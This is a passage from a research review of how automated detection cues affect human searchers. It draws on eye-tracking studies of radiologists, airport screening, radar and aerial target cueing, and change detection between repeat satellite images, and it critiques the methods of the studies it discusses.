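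Most of this evidence comes from one research network, and Schwaninger is an author of every experiment with professional screeners described here. The 2022 and 2025 experiments each took place at a single airport and used a simulated detection system. A trial at working checkpoints could measure how many test bombs and knives get through under each procedure, how many searches are done, and how long passengers are delayed.

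### 3D scanners and automatic weapon detection

3D scanners could make automatic search practical by reducing false alarms. They use computed tomography, circling the bag and taking hundreds of images from slightly different angles. European standards for detecting explosives in cabin bags have three levels, C1 to C3. *Next major advance in checkpoint security*, an account by the manufacturer Smiths Detection, states that C3 requires this kind of scanner. European rules already allow passengers to leave electronics in their bags when an airport uses a C2 system, which can work with ordinary X-ray images taken from several angles.

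In 2025, Huegli and colleagues wrote that 3D scanners were becoming more common at airports and could soon achieve false alarm rates below 5%. If 1.5% of images contained an explosive, a scanner with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% would be correct in about 20% of its alarms. Because most alarms would be wrong, screeners who judged them on screen could still fall into the habit of dismissing them. But the number of bags to search would be within the limit that was manageable in the simulations.

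Automated weapon detection systems would mark guns and knives as well as explosives. Chavaillaz and colleagues reported in 2019 that airports were testing such systems. If a system falsely marks an explosive in a bag but can also mark a real knife there, the screener no longer has to find the knife unaided. But screeners would also have more reason to assume an unmarked bag contains no knives, and might search it less carefully.

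The greatest change would be to show screeners only the bags that trigger an alarm. Smiths Detection says this arrangement, called alarm-only viewing, is established for suitably certified hold-baggage systems and will soon reach passenger checkpoints. The software would then be the first reader, and if it detected only explosives, screeners would never see a gun or knife in a bag that triggered no alarm. Alarm-only viewing at a passenger checkpoint therefore requires weapon detection good enough to replace the screener's search.

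## Eye tracking: where people look when software marks the image

When an airport screener misses a knife beside a false alarm, an eye tracker can help show whether the screener ever looked at the knife. It films the eyes and estimates which point of the image the person is looking at, between 60 and 1,000 times a second depending on the device.

When people look at a still picture, their eyes pause, usually for a fraction of a second, then jump somewhere else. Each pause is called a fixation. Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, counted a fixation when the gaze stayed within 1.5 degrees of its starting point for at least a tenth of a second. (One degree is about a centimetre on a screen 60 cm away.) Researchers use fixations to calculate how long the gaze stays on a target in total (dwell time), how soon it first lands there (time to first fixation), and what share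 of the image lies close to where the person looked (coverage).

### Three kinds of miss

Kundel, Nodine and Carmody used eye-tracking records in 1978 to classify the lung nodules that film readers missed. They placed recognition errors, in which the reader looks at the target only briefly, between the search errors and decision errors described earlier. Researchers often separate recognition errors from decision errors at a dwell time of about one second.

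The share of misses that are search errors depends on the task. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017) cites a finding that readers never looked at about a third of the nodules they missed in lung cancer screening. The figure was about 10% in the 1995 study of chest radiographs mentioned earlier, and about half for second targets in Cain, Adamo and Mitroff's letter searches.

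People can look at something without noticing it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching for lung nodules failed to report a gorilla the size of a matchbook, although most of them had looked at it.

Dwell time is also an imperfect sign of what a person was thinking, and detection software makes it harder to interpret because a box draws and holds the gaze. If a reader rejects a correct box after two seconds, the miss counts as a decision error, but without the box the reader might never have looked there. Sorting errors by dwell time is therefore most useful for uncued targets, where no mark has directly affected the dwell time.

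### What a coverage figure depends on

People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so researchers have to assume how far useful vision extends. Du-Crow and colleagues counted everything within 2.5 degrees of each fixation as covered. On their display, a circle of that radius takes up roughly 7% of the image, while one with a radius of 1.1 degrees would take up a little over 1%. The same eye movements can therefore produce very different coverage figures.

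The right radius also depends on the target. A person may notice a large bright object well away from the point of gaze but have to look almost directly at a faint one. A single radius will make the search look more thorough than it was for faint targets and less thorough than it was for obvious ones.

Overhead images add the problem of scale. Gaze studies of cued search have mostly used medical images or laboratory displays, which a person can often search at a single magnification. Suppose a satellite scene 10 km across fills a screen 50 cm wide, and the analyst sits 60 cm away. A circle with a radius of 2.5 degrees then covers about 0.86 square kilometres, and a 5-metre vehicle is a quarter of a millimetre long on the screen. A coverage program would count the vehicle as seen when the analyst could not have recognised it. Zooming in tenfold cuts the area in the circle to a hundredth. A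 useful coverage figure for satellite imagery would count only the ground that the analyst viewed at a magnification high enough to show the target.

### Lower coverage with and without extra misses

In two experiments published in 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tracked the eyes of 47 untrained people searching for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background. In some searches, simulated software marked 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls. Other searches had no marks.

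In one experiment, the marks mainly showed people where a T might be. They raised people's d′, but people missed unmarked Ts more often than equivalent Ts in searches without software. In the other experiment, the marks mainly helped people judge whether an item was a T. These marks had no measurable benefit, and they didn't measurably reduce detection of unmarked Ts.

People who saw marks searched less of the image in both experiments. Drew and Williams attribute the poor detection of unmarked targets to marks drawing attention away from the rest of the image. That fits the experiment in which people with marks missed more unmarked targets, but in the other experiment people also searched less of the image, with no detectable increase in misses. Reduced coverage alone therefore doesn't show that people are missing more.

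The 2019 test of second-reader use by Du-Crow and colleagues, described earlier, also found that people covered less of the image without missing significantly more unmarked targets. But that coverage figure is only for the search before the marks appeared, so people may have made up for a hasty first look afterwards.

Marks shown only on request did not have this effect. In the 2020 experiments, volunteers again searched synthetic images for clusters of calcium specks, but a mark appeared only if they clicked on a place that the software had detected. Coverage was 65.1% without the software and 66.0% with it, and the hit rate hardly changed (67.3% and 65.7%). People who have to find a suspicious place before they can see a mark on it have less reason to cut their search short. The volunteers also got little help from the software, since they typically opened only 15 of the 36 correct marks.

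In a second experiment, some images came with a score from 1 to 10 for how likely they were to contain a cluster. People spent over 10% longer on images that scored above 5 than on the same images without a score, and over 5% less time on those that scored below 4. They also reported more false clusters on high-scoring images. A score for a whole image can change how thoroughly people search, even though it doesn't mark a location.

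### Radiologists who covered less and radiologists who covered more

Two recent studies of radiologists reached opposite results on coverage. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eye movements of 12 breast screening radiologists reading mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) tracked three radiologists reading 180 chest radiographs, 120 of which showed a nodule or mass.

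| | Gommers and colleagues | Matsumoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Marks | Commercial AI | Simulated boxes, visible from the start |
| Radius or margin for coverage | 2.5 degrees around fixations | About 1.1 degrees along the whole gaze path |
| Coverage with software | Fell from 11.1% to 9.5% of the breast | Rose by 10.5 points of the lung area |
| Reading time | No clear change (about 30 seconds) | 4.9 seconds longer |
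| Time to first fixation on the lesion | No clear change | 1.3 seconds shorter |
| Time spent on the lesion | 1.0 second longer | 1.3 seconds longer |

The mammogram readers became more accurate, with the area under their receiver operating characteristic curve rising from 0.93 to 0.97. Their hit rate also rose, from 81.7% to 87.2%, but this difference fell just short of significance. According to *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a summary of the study, the numbers of search, recognition and decision errors did not differ significantly. The radiologists could choose when to switch on the AI's region markers, and they tended to look over more of the breast before doing so, which may explain why they did not look at the cancers any sooner with the software.

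On average, the radiologists performed no worse when they looked at less of the image, but they could still have missed more of the cancers that the software left unmarked.

Matsumoto and colleagues describe their readers' pattern as "find fast, verify thoroughly". Only about 1.3 of the extra 4.9 seconds went to the lesion, so the readers also spent longer elsewhere. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports a similar pattern for CT scans of the bowel, where marks led readers to look at polyps sooner but take longer to read the scans.

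The three radiologists in the chest study may have taken longer with boxes simply because they all did that session first. They read the images without boxes at least two weeks later, when they already knew the task and the display. The gaze analysis also covered only the 96 lesions that had a correct box, so it cannot show how people search for an uncued target.

The study's accuracy figures include 24 uncued lesions, 12 in images with no box and 12 in images with a box in the wrong place. Subtracting the correctly marked lesions from each reader's total gives the number of uncued lesions that reader found.

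| Reader | Found without boxes | Found with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Radiologist 2 | 16 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Radiologist 3 | 11 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

Radiologist 2 almost always agreed with the software, and found 95 of the 96 correctly marked lesions but only two of the 12 in images without a box and none of the 12 in images with a wrong box. The other two readers found slightly more uncued lesions with the boxes than without. An average would not describe any of the three readers, and three are too few to show which response is typical.

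On the correctly marked images, Radiologist 2's median lung coverage rose from 47% without boxes to 53% with them, so it would not have predicted the missed lesions. This reader was much faster than the others in both sessions, at around 5 seconds per image, and covered less of the lungs. Explaining the missed lesions would require the gaze data from the images where the boxes failed.

### Waste avoided or search abandoned

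When coverage falls, people may be skipping places where they would have found nothing anyway, or they may be skipping places that contain targets. Coverage can also stay the same while people become more willing to dismiss what they see. The table gives hypothetical results for the same 100 uncued targets in each case.

| | No software | Waste avoided | Search abandoned | Silence taken as reassurance |
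|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Never looked at | 10 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Looked at too briefly | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Looked at and dismissed | 12 | 12 | 10 | 27 |
| Found | 70 | 70 | 58 | 55 |

To tell these apart, an experiment needs to compare the same uncued targets with and without software, in a balanced design, and record whether people looked at each one. Adding a condition in which people must view every part of the image before answering also helps. If hits on uncued targets recover in that condition, the unfinished search was causing misses. Even then, stopping early might have been a sensible use of limited time.

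The study by Taib and colleagues comes closer to this than the other studies of radiologists, because its test set included cancers that the AI had missed. Readers found far fewer of these cancers with the AI than without it, and their fixation rate on these cases fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Hall quotes the researchers attributing the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort".

The change in eye movements, a drop of less than one fixation over 25 seconds, seems too small to support that explanation. Fixation rate also doesn't measure where people looked, so the readers may have looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them because no mark appeared. Sorting the misses into the three kinds would help settle whether they did.

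The order of the sessions is a problem here as well. These readers always worked without the AI first, the reverse of the order in the chest study. In both studies people looked around less in the second session, as one would expect if they became quicker with practice. But Hall reports that the mammogram readers' fixations changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, which counts against this explanation for them because practice should have affected the other cases too.

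Coverage also doesn't measure the order in which people look. In *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Belde, Kapaj and colleagues divided chest radiographs into a grid of 49 squares and recorded the sequence of squares each reader looked at. They then counted the squares they would have to add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into another. A reader who follows a fixed routine produces similar sequences from image to image.

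Six trainees searched less systematically when an AI marked the images, and this continued after the marks were gone. Six experts did not change how they searched. A routine makes it easier to know which areas are still unsearched, so losing it could matter most when the software misses something. But the finding is about gaze paths, not the number of lesions found, and tiredness may have contributed because the period without AI came first.

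### Showing people where they have looked

If people miss uncued targets because they never look at them, a display of the unsearched areas might help, since people are poor at remembering where they have looked. Drew and Williams cite an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then tried to mark where their eyes had paused. Their marks were no more accurate than their guesses about where somebody else had looked.

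Drew and Williams ran six experiments with 109 people to test displays that show which parts of an image a person has already looked at. People searched for a small, faint shape hidden in an outdoor scene or, in one experiment, in an artificial texture. In the first three experiments, they could hold down a key to see a red overlay on the areas they had not yet looked at, or on those they had. In the fourth, grey rectangles covered the whole picture and faded only where people looked, which made searches much longer. None of these displays improved accuracy.

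In the last two experiments, people gave an answer, then saw only the 10 of 24 areas they had looked at the least, and could change their answer. The hit rate rose from 71% to 80% in the fifth experiment, but there was no benefit in the sixth, where the only difference was that targets were more frequent.

The gain in the fifth experiment probably did not come from the reminders. When an image contained a target, the target was in one of the 10 highlighted areas only about 8% of the time, and people found fewer than half of those highlighted targets. The reminders can therefore account for at most about 4 of the 9 points. Drew and Williams conclude that the improvement was most likely due to chance.

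These figures also suggest why the displays failed. People had usually spent some time looking at the part of the picture that held the target, so most of their misses were probably failures to recognise it. Showing them where they had not looked could do little to prevent those misses. However, the scenes had no detection marks, so the experiments did not test whether the displays help when marks lead people to leave areas unsearched.

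Imagery analysts could get a rough version of this feedback without an eye tracker. The viewing software could record which parts of a scene the analyst displayed and at what magnification, then list the parts that never appeared in enough detail to show the target. It could start with parts where the detection software had scored something just below its cut-off. This would help with targets in areas the analyst never examined, but not with a vehicle that the analyst looked at and mistook for a shed.

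## Experiments with aerial, radar and satellite images

People who search overhead images without software often miss a quarter or more of the targets. In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 expert analysts from the Israeli Air Force on synthetic aperture radar images. This type of radar builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path, and the images are hard to interpret because they do not look like photographs. Each image contained 10 to 18 planted objects, some of which were targets. In three sets of unmarked images, the analysts found 58%, 69% and 66% of the targets and wrongly reported 18–26% of the other objects as targets.

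*Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) reports similar figures for colour video from a very small aircraft flying about 50 metres above the ground. In one experiment, 24 employees of a US air force base found about 75% of the targets. In another, 16 employees found 78% when they watched one video and 68% when they watched four at once, although the two conditions used different footage.

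Ewing, Redding and Kettler (2007), in *Human target detection performance using synthetic-aperture radar imagery in a quasi-operational context*, tested image analysts under conditions close to their normal work. Background clutter and target contrast explained most of the variation in how often the analysts detected the target. Clutter also causes trouble for detection software, so it is one likely source of the shared difficulty described earlier.

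### Four boxes on every radar image

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) examined what happens when software marks only the wrong places in a radar image. Twelve volunteers from a US air force base looked for a Scud missile launcher in images of ground about 600 metres across. Every image contained the launcher, a similar-looking truck and a communications van. The volunteers clicked on the launcher and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They searched 180 images with four white boxes on each, and the same 180 without boxes.

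A real detection program had chosen where to place the boxes. In a third of the images, all four boxes were false alarms on the background. In another third, the launcher and the truck each had a box, and in the rest, all three vehicles did. The remaining boxes were also false alarms. The table shows how often the volunteers found the launcher.

| Boxes on | Open ground | Beside a line of trees | Among scattered trees | All sites |
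|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Launcher and truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| Launcher, truck and van | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |
| All images with boxes | 94% | 83% | 62% | 79% |
| The same images without boxes | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |

Average accuracy was 79% with or without boxes. If the differences are taken at face value, the false boxes lowered the volunteers' accuracy by 8 points on a third of the images, while the correct ones raised it by 1 point on another third and 9 points on the rest, a net effect of less than 1 point. See and colleagues conclude that people do worse with only false boxes than with no boxes at all.

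That conclusion is not safe, because the unaided 79% covers all 180 images. Each kind of boxing was used on a different set of 60 images. The volunteers also searched those images without boxes, but See and colleagues do not report the unaided results for each set. If the program missed the launcher where it was hard to see, people would have found it less often in those images even without boxes. Suppose the boxes had no effect, and people would have scored 71%, 80% and 88% on the three sets without them. The unaided average would then be about 80%, almost the same as the 79% the volunteers achieved.

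Differences between the images explain the results for the separate sites much more easily than the boxes do. At every site, average accuracy with boxes is within 3 points of accuracy without them. If the boxes had caused the differences between the groups of images, large gains and losses would have had to cancel out at each site. The boxes would also have had a strange effect on open ground, where the volunteers found every launcher when all the boxes were wrong but only 86% when all three vehicles had a box.

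The researchers also had only 98 different scenes for the 180 trials, and 11 of those were mirror images of others. Each combination of site and boxing therefore averaged about 11 scenes, so a few unusually easy or hard ones could change its result a lot.

False boxes may still have misled some volunteers. In images with scattered trees, the standard deviation of accuracy across volunteers was 29 points when there were only false boxes, compared with 6 points when the launcher and truck had boxes. Volunteers may instead have differed in how well they coped with the hardest images.

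Eckstein and Irvine (2001) argue in *Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition* that tests of software for imagery analysts must isolate the software's effect from everything else that influences performance. For each group of 60 images, See and colleagues had the data to do this.

The boxes most clearly changed the volunteers' confidence, which rose from 4.1 to 4.4 overall and from 3.1 to 3.8 among scattered trees, where accuracy stayed about the same. The images were the same in each comparison. See and colleagues consider the extra confidence a benefit, but it could be harmful if somebody has to decide whether to act on an analyst's report. When the launcher and truck had boxes among scattered trees, the volunteers' average confidence was 4.3, but they were right only 53% of the time, about the same as picking one of the two vehicles at random.

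The boxes did not save time overall. On open ground, where the launcher was easy to find, they increased the average search from 3.2 to 4.3 seconds. Among scattered trees, the volunteers took 14.5 seconds to find a launcher when every box was wrong, compared with about 8.5 seconds without boxes. But those times again come from different sets of images, and across all boxed images at that site, the average search was slightly shorter than without boxes.

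None of the volunteers had used radar sensors in operations, although nine had taken part in earlier experiments with radar images. Every image contained a launcher, so a volunteer who had correctly rejected all four boxes could be certain that it was elsewhere in the image and had reason to keep looking. An analyst searching for rare targets would usually find nothing after rejecting the boxes, and might well stop sooner.

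### How many false boxes people tolerate

The detection program marked up to 51 places in a single image. See and colleagues showed only the four highest-scoring places, because earlier studies suggested that people would not tolerate more than four false alarms.

Fulkerson (1980) had people search radar images for missile sites, depots, convoys or armoured battalions. The target was always marked, and there were one, four or eight false marks elsewhere. People did significantly better with marks than without only when there was one false mark, although their results with one and four false marks did not differ significantly. They found more than four false marks distracting, but were uneasy when there were too few.

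Jauer and colleagues (1986) found a stricter limit in a simulated radar task. People found 67% of the targets without software. With software, they found 93% when there were no false alarms and 90% with one per image, but only 67% with three. After reviewing these and other studies, See and colleagues conclude that people perform best when software finds at least 70% of targets and raises no more than four false alarms per image, though Jauer and colleagues' results suggest that even three can be too many.

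The share of marks that are correct may matter more than the number of false ones. Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996) had people look for targets among seven to ten distorted silhouettes, about half of which were targets. Two versions of the software each marked 90% of the targets, along with either 10% or 40% of the other objects. People did better with either version than without software. Because about half the objects were targets, about 70% of the marks would have been correct even in the less accurate version. By comparison, only 25% of the marks are correct in an image with one correct mark and three false ones.

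People in that experiment could also ask the software what a marked object resembled. Of the kinds of information available, a list of the three closest matches helped most when the software was accurate and least when it was inaccurate. In a follow-up, people with software found more targets than people without it but took about 25% longer to decide, perhaps because asking for the extra information took time.

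In *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991) had people rate the tactical value of 16 simulated systems that marked targets in infrared images. Only two scored above 50 out of 100. Those two found 70% or 90% of the targets and raised no more than one false alarm per display. The ratings indicate which systems people would accept, but not whether the systems would help them find more targets.

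People may dislike false alarms more than the effect on their performance justifies. In Bartlett's baggage experiment, an aid's false alarms hurt performance no more than its misses did.

A limit on false alarms per image also means little unless the size of the image is known. See and colleagues' images each covered about 0.37 square kilometres. Marcum and colleagues searched a stretch of Chinese coast that would fill about 240,000 such images. One false box per image would produce that many false boxes, compared with the 2,079 candidates on their actual list. For broad searches, false alarms per square kilometre, or per hour of an analyst's time, are a more useful measure.

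### Air force analysts who knew how often the boxes were right

Setter and colleagues tested whether the reliability of the boxes changes how analysts use them. Before each set of images, they told the 12 Israeli analysts whether the red boxes would be correct 80%, 50% or 33% of the time. Each set contained 12 images. The analysts also searched mirror images of the same scenes without boxes, which largely controls for differences in difficulty between images.

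| Share of boxes that were correct | Hit rate without boxes | Hit rate with boxes | False alarm rate without boxes | False alarm rate with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 71% | 18% | 27% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 24% | 23% |
| 33% | 66% | 52% | 26% | 21% |

The analysts found more targets but also raised more false alarms when most of the boxes were right, and both rates fell when most were wrong. Setter and colleagues conclude that the boxes changed the analysts' criterion rather than their ability to tell targets from other objects. Applying the earlier formulae to the average rates gives a d′ of 1.12 without boxes and 1.16 with the most reliable ones. For the least reliable ones, d′ falls from 1.06 to 0.87, but the paper's own d′ values rise. These results are therefore not good evidence that the boxes changed d′.

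The fall of about 14 points in the hit rate has two possible causes. The analysts may have dismissed targets that had a correct box, because they knew that most boxes were wrong. They may also have overlooked targets without a box. Setter and colleagues describe the second danger in their introduction but do not report results for boxed and unboxed targets separately. Telling analysts that a third of the boxes are correct may help them judge a box, but it does not show them how many targets the software has left unmarked.

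Some of the caution could have been reasonable. If more than a third of the planted objects were targets, an object marked by a box that was right only a third of the time would be less likely to be a target than the average planted object. The paper does not give the share of objects that were targets, so it is unclear how much the analysts should have changed their criterion.

Setter and colleagues recommend giving analysts a valid estimate of the software's reliability. They also expect a confidence level for each object to help more than a single figure for the whole system. Soft highlighting is one way to show such information.

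### Video from small aircraft

In another experiment by Carretta and colleagues, cues made no measurable difference to how many targets people found. Eighteen employees of the air force base watched simulated video from small aircraft following city roads, with one, two or four videos playing at once. Each five-minute video showed 250 parked vehicles, and the 10 targets among them were sport-utility vehicles with the tailgate open.

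| Software | Targets marked per video | Other vehicles marked per video | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95.2% |
| Less accurate | 6 of 10 | 5 of 240 | 94.6% |
| More accurate | 9 of 10 | 2 of 240 | 94.4% |

People missed so few targets without software that cues could hardly have helped. Carretta and colleagues also point out that people had to keep scanning all the videos anyway, so a mark on the screen saved them little effort. They suggest testing sounds or vibrations that would direct a person to the right video.

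The researchers did not report marked and unmarked targets separately, but their results do limit how large the harm could be. The less accurate software left 40% of the targets unmarked, and people using it missed 5.4% of all targets. Even if every target they missed was unmarked, they missed at most about 14% of the unmarked ones. When people watched four videos at once, the same calculation gives a limit of 26%, compared with the 9% of all targets missed by people without software. A moderate loss is therefore still possible under the heavier workload. Each group had only six people.

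### Cues on head-worn displays

Soldiers can also see cues through a head-worn display, which draws arrows or frames over their view of the surroundings. *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) describes a series of military simulations that Yeh, Wickens and others published between 1999 and 2003. People made better use of cues on a head-worn display than of similar cues on a screen they had to look down at. But the head-worn cues made them less likely to detect small targets that had no cue.

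Warden and colleagues attribute this loss to clutter, since symbols drawn over the scene can hide small objects. A later paper from the same group, *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, points instead to attention, and notes that the uncued objects people missed included high-priority threats. Smaller or fainter symbols should help if clutter is the cause, but if the cue is holding people's attention, they would need a reason to look elsewhere after checking it. These simulations compared two ways of showing a cue, so the loss is relative to a hand-held or other lowered display. It does not show how many uncued targets people would have found without cues.

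The later paper also reports a new experiment on cues that are sometimes wrong. Students looked for one of 48 block models placed around a room, and for half of the students the cue failed on 17% of the trials. When a head-worn arrow pointed to the right model, these students were correct 89% of the time. When it pointed to a lookalike, they were correct 13% of the time, compared with about 65% for people searching without a cue.

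A picture of the model the students were looking for did less harm than the arrow. Accuracy was 80% when that model was in the room and 43% when only a lookalike was there. The picture still showed the right model, so students could compare it with what they had found, whereas students given the arrow had to rely on memory. An imagery tool could show a reference picture beside each detection.

However, these errors were all false alarms, because the real target was missing from the room whenever the arrow was wrong. The experiment shows how readily people accept a marked lookalike, but not whether a wrong mark makes them miss a real target elsewhere. Each student also saw only two failures with each type of cue.

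A slightly misplaced cue is much less harmful. In *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues* (Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues, 2024), 29 US soldiers searched simulated infrared scenes for one person with a rifle among a row of unarmed people. They used a desktop monitor with realistic sensor controls and had 60 seconds per scene. Some scenes had no cue, and in others the cue was exactly on the target or 1, 3 or 5 degrees to one side. The table gives the results at the longest range.

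| Cue | Targets found |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Exactly on the target | 99% |
| 1 degree off | 99% |
| 3 degrees off | 95% |
| 5 degrees off | 95% |

The sensor's widest view was 8 degrees across, so a soldier who centred it on a cue 5 degrees off had to turn further to see the target. Even these cues shortened the search at the longest range by about 13 seconds on average, because they were always fairly close to the target and the soldiers could search around them. In satellite imagery, a box displaced by a small mapping error might be just as useful, provided the analyst knows to look around it. Because each scene had only one target, the experiment could not show whether the cues would distract people from a second one.

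### Working analysts, large areas and rare targets

Of these cueing tests, only Setter and colleagues' experiment used working imagery analysts. The others used base employees, students or soldiers, and all of them covered small scenes.

| Experiment | Searchers | Scene | Targets | Separate results for unmarked targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues | 12 base volunteers | Radar image about 600 metres across | One in every image | Yes, but without unaided results for the same images |
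| Setter and colleagues | 12 air force analysts | Radar image with 10–18 planted objects | Some of the objects | No |
| Carretta and colleagues | 18 base employees | Simulated street video | 10 among 250 vehicles | No |
| Graybeal and colleagues | 29 soldiers | Simulated infrared view | One in every scene | No, every cue was for the only target |

Targets were rarest in the video experiment, where they made up only 4% of the vehicles, but 10 still appeared in five minutes, an average of one every 30 seconds. An analyst looking for missile sites along a coast may search for hours without seeing one, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that the analyst would miss a much larger share of them.

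Two of the experiments also had no scenes in which the software was running but marked nothing, which is where reliance on it should do the most harm. See and colleagues put four boxes on every image in the condition with software, and Graybeal and colleagues put a mark near the target in every cued scene. People therefore never had to decide whether to trust the absence of marks, as analysts covering a large region would have to do for most of the area.

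## Experiments on spotting changes between repeat images

Analysts who monitor a region usually have earlier images of it, so they can look for changes. People are surprisingly bad at this comparison. When a truck pulls onto an empty lot, its movement draws the eye. But if a blank screen, a film cut or a shift in viewpoint hides the movement, people who see the scene before and after can still miss a large difference, an effect psychologists call change blindness.

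Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, used a flickering display to test how people spot changes between images. A photograph alternated with an altered copy, with an 80-millisecond grey blank between pictures. In each of the 48 scenes, one object changed colour, moved, or appeared and disappeared. Ten people per experiment pressed a key when they saw the change, then described it. The researchers called a change "central" if at least three of five other people had mentioned the object when describing the scene, and "marginal" if none had.

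| Display | Type of change | Average time to find it |
|---|---|---|
| With blanks | Marginal | 10.9 seconds |
| With blanks | Central | 4.7 seconds |
| Without blanks | Either | 0.9 seconds |

Some marginal changes took more than 50 seconds to find, although marginal changes were on average over 20% larger than central ones. Showing each picture for longer made little difference. Naming the changed object beforehand greatly shortened the search, so the changes were visible to viewers who knew what to look for.

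Rensink and colleagues conclude that people see a change only if they pay attention to the object that changes. *What modern vision science reveals about the awareness puzzle* (2017) argues that the limits of peripheral vision also contribute to missed changes, because some changes are hard to make out far from where a person is looking. Under either explanation, an analyst can have both images on the screen and miss a new vehicle.

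In one condition, half of the names given as cues were wrong. These wrong cues slowed people only slightly, and the difference could have been due to chance. This is weak evidence that wrong marks on satellite images would do little harm, because every flickering display contained a change, so people knew to keep looking. A word also does not draw the eyes to a location as a box does.

### Two overhead images taken days apart

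Satellite images taken days apart carry no motion signal, and almost everything in them differs slightly. A building 10 metres high casts a shadow of about 6 metres when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon, and about 17 metres when it is at 30 degrees. If the satellite views the building from 20 degrees off vertical instead of directly overhead, the roof shifts by 3.6 metres relative to the ground. Trees also lose their leaves, and snow or crops can change the colour of whole fields.

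Flicking directly between two well-aligned images restores some of the motion signal present in the displays without blanks. But shadows and rooftops then appear to jump too, which makes a new vehicle stand out less.

People may be fairly good at disregarding shadows. *Visual attention in change blindness for objects and shadows* cites research suggesting that people miss changes in shadows more often than changes in objects. Disregarding shadows usually helps an analyst, but a thin mast seen from above may be almost invisible except for its shadow.

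Lansdale, Underwood and Davies (2010), in *Something Overlooked?*, tracked the eyes of expert analysts and untrained viewers as they looked for changes in aerial photographs and tried to remember where things were. According to *Performance and confusion effects for gist perception of scenes* (Skog et al., 2025), the experts were surveyors at Ordnance Survey, Great Britain's mapping agency. The experts were more accurate in both tasks and, unlike the untrained viewers, did not keep looking at visually striking areas.

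Even so, both groups' performance depended strongly on how striking an area was. Lansdale and colleagues suggest that experts use their knowledge to decide where to look, but that everyone uses striking features as landmarks to remember positions. If so, training may not help much where landmarks are scarce, for instance when one shed disappears from a long row of similar sheds.

Even experts often disagree about whether anything has changed. In *Comparing experts and novices in Martian surface feature change detection and identification*, Wardlaw, Sprinks and colleagues had people flick between two satellite images of the same place on Mars and mark any changed feature. The experts were 22 planetary scientists, mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and the novices were online volunteers. At least two experts viewed each of 563 image pairs, and 175 of those pairs had a change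 marked by at least one expert. On average, only 56% of the experts who viewed one of those 175 pairs marked a change.

The corresponding figure for novices was 41%, but it is not directly comparable with the experts' figure. About three experts and four novices viewed each pair, so a change that only one viewer in a group marked typically scored 33% among experts and 25% among novices. Across all pairs, the two groups' levels of agreement did not differ significantly.

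The groups differed more over what had changed. The table covers 434 pairs that at least two experts and two novices viewed.

| Feature that changed | Pairs marked by experts | Share where novices marked the same feature |
|---|---|---|
| Dust devil track | 50 | 52% |
| Slope streak | 29 | 24% |
| Impact crater | 20 | 25% |
| Dune | 19 | 21% |
| Seasonal fan | 12 | 17% |
| Gully | 5 | 0% |

Nobody could check the ground on Mars, so these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. Some experts also said the images were often too poor to judge, and that they tended to answer "no change" when unsure. Imagery analysts may do better with vehicles and buildings, which have more definite shapes than dust and sand.

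### How software finds changes

Automatic change detection usually has four steps:

1. Align the two images so that each pixel shows the same piece of ground in both.
2. Compare them, either pixel by pixel or by features that a neural network has learned to extract.
3. Give each place a score for how much it differs, and keep those above a cut-off.
4. Draw a box or outline around the places that remain.

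The program used in the Mars study compared images to detect altered texture, new patches, small new features and movement. It scored each from 0 to 1 and combined the scores into one number to compare with the cut-off.

Small errors in aligning the images can produce many false marks. If two images of a building 20 metres square are misaligned by 1 metre, a strip of false change 1 metre wide appears along each of two sides. Together the strips cover 40 square metres, twice the area of a truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. Software could discard narrow strips, but it might then also discard a parked trailer.

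Shadows and seasons cause false marks even when the images are perfectly aligned, because they change the pixels. Wagstaff (2010) points out that someone still has to work out what a group of changed pixels represents. Learned features can help by responding less to brightness and more to the kind of object. *Change Detection in Surface Features on Mars* describes neural networks meant to be less sensitive to lighting and image quality, and less dependent on exact alignment.

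In the Mars study, software had chosen all 868 image pairs as likely changes. The experts marked no change in 388 (69%) of the 563 pairs that at least two of them viewed. Some of these may have been real changes that the experts missed, but many were probably false alarms. The study cannot show how many changes the software missed, because the software acted as a first reader and nobody looked at the pairs it had passed over.

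### Targets that have not changed

Even a perfect change detector leaves some targets unmarked, because an object that appears in both images is not a change.

| Earlier image | Later image | Mark from a perfect change detector |
|---|---|---|
| Empty ground | Launcher | On the launcher |
| Launcher | Empty ground | On the empty ground |
| Launcher | Same launcher in the same place | None |

Suppose a region contains 100 launchers, and an analyst finds 70 of them in a full search of the first image, then checks only the places where the software marks a change. However good the software is, it won't mark the other 30 while they stay in place. It may first mark a missed launcher after the launcher has driven away, when the later image shows only bare ground.

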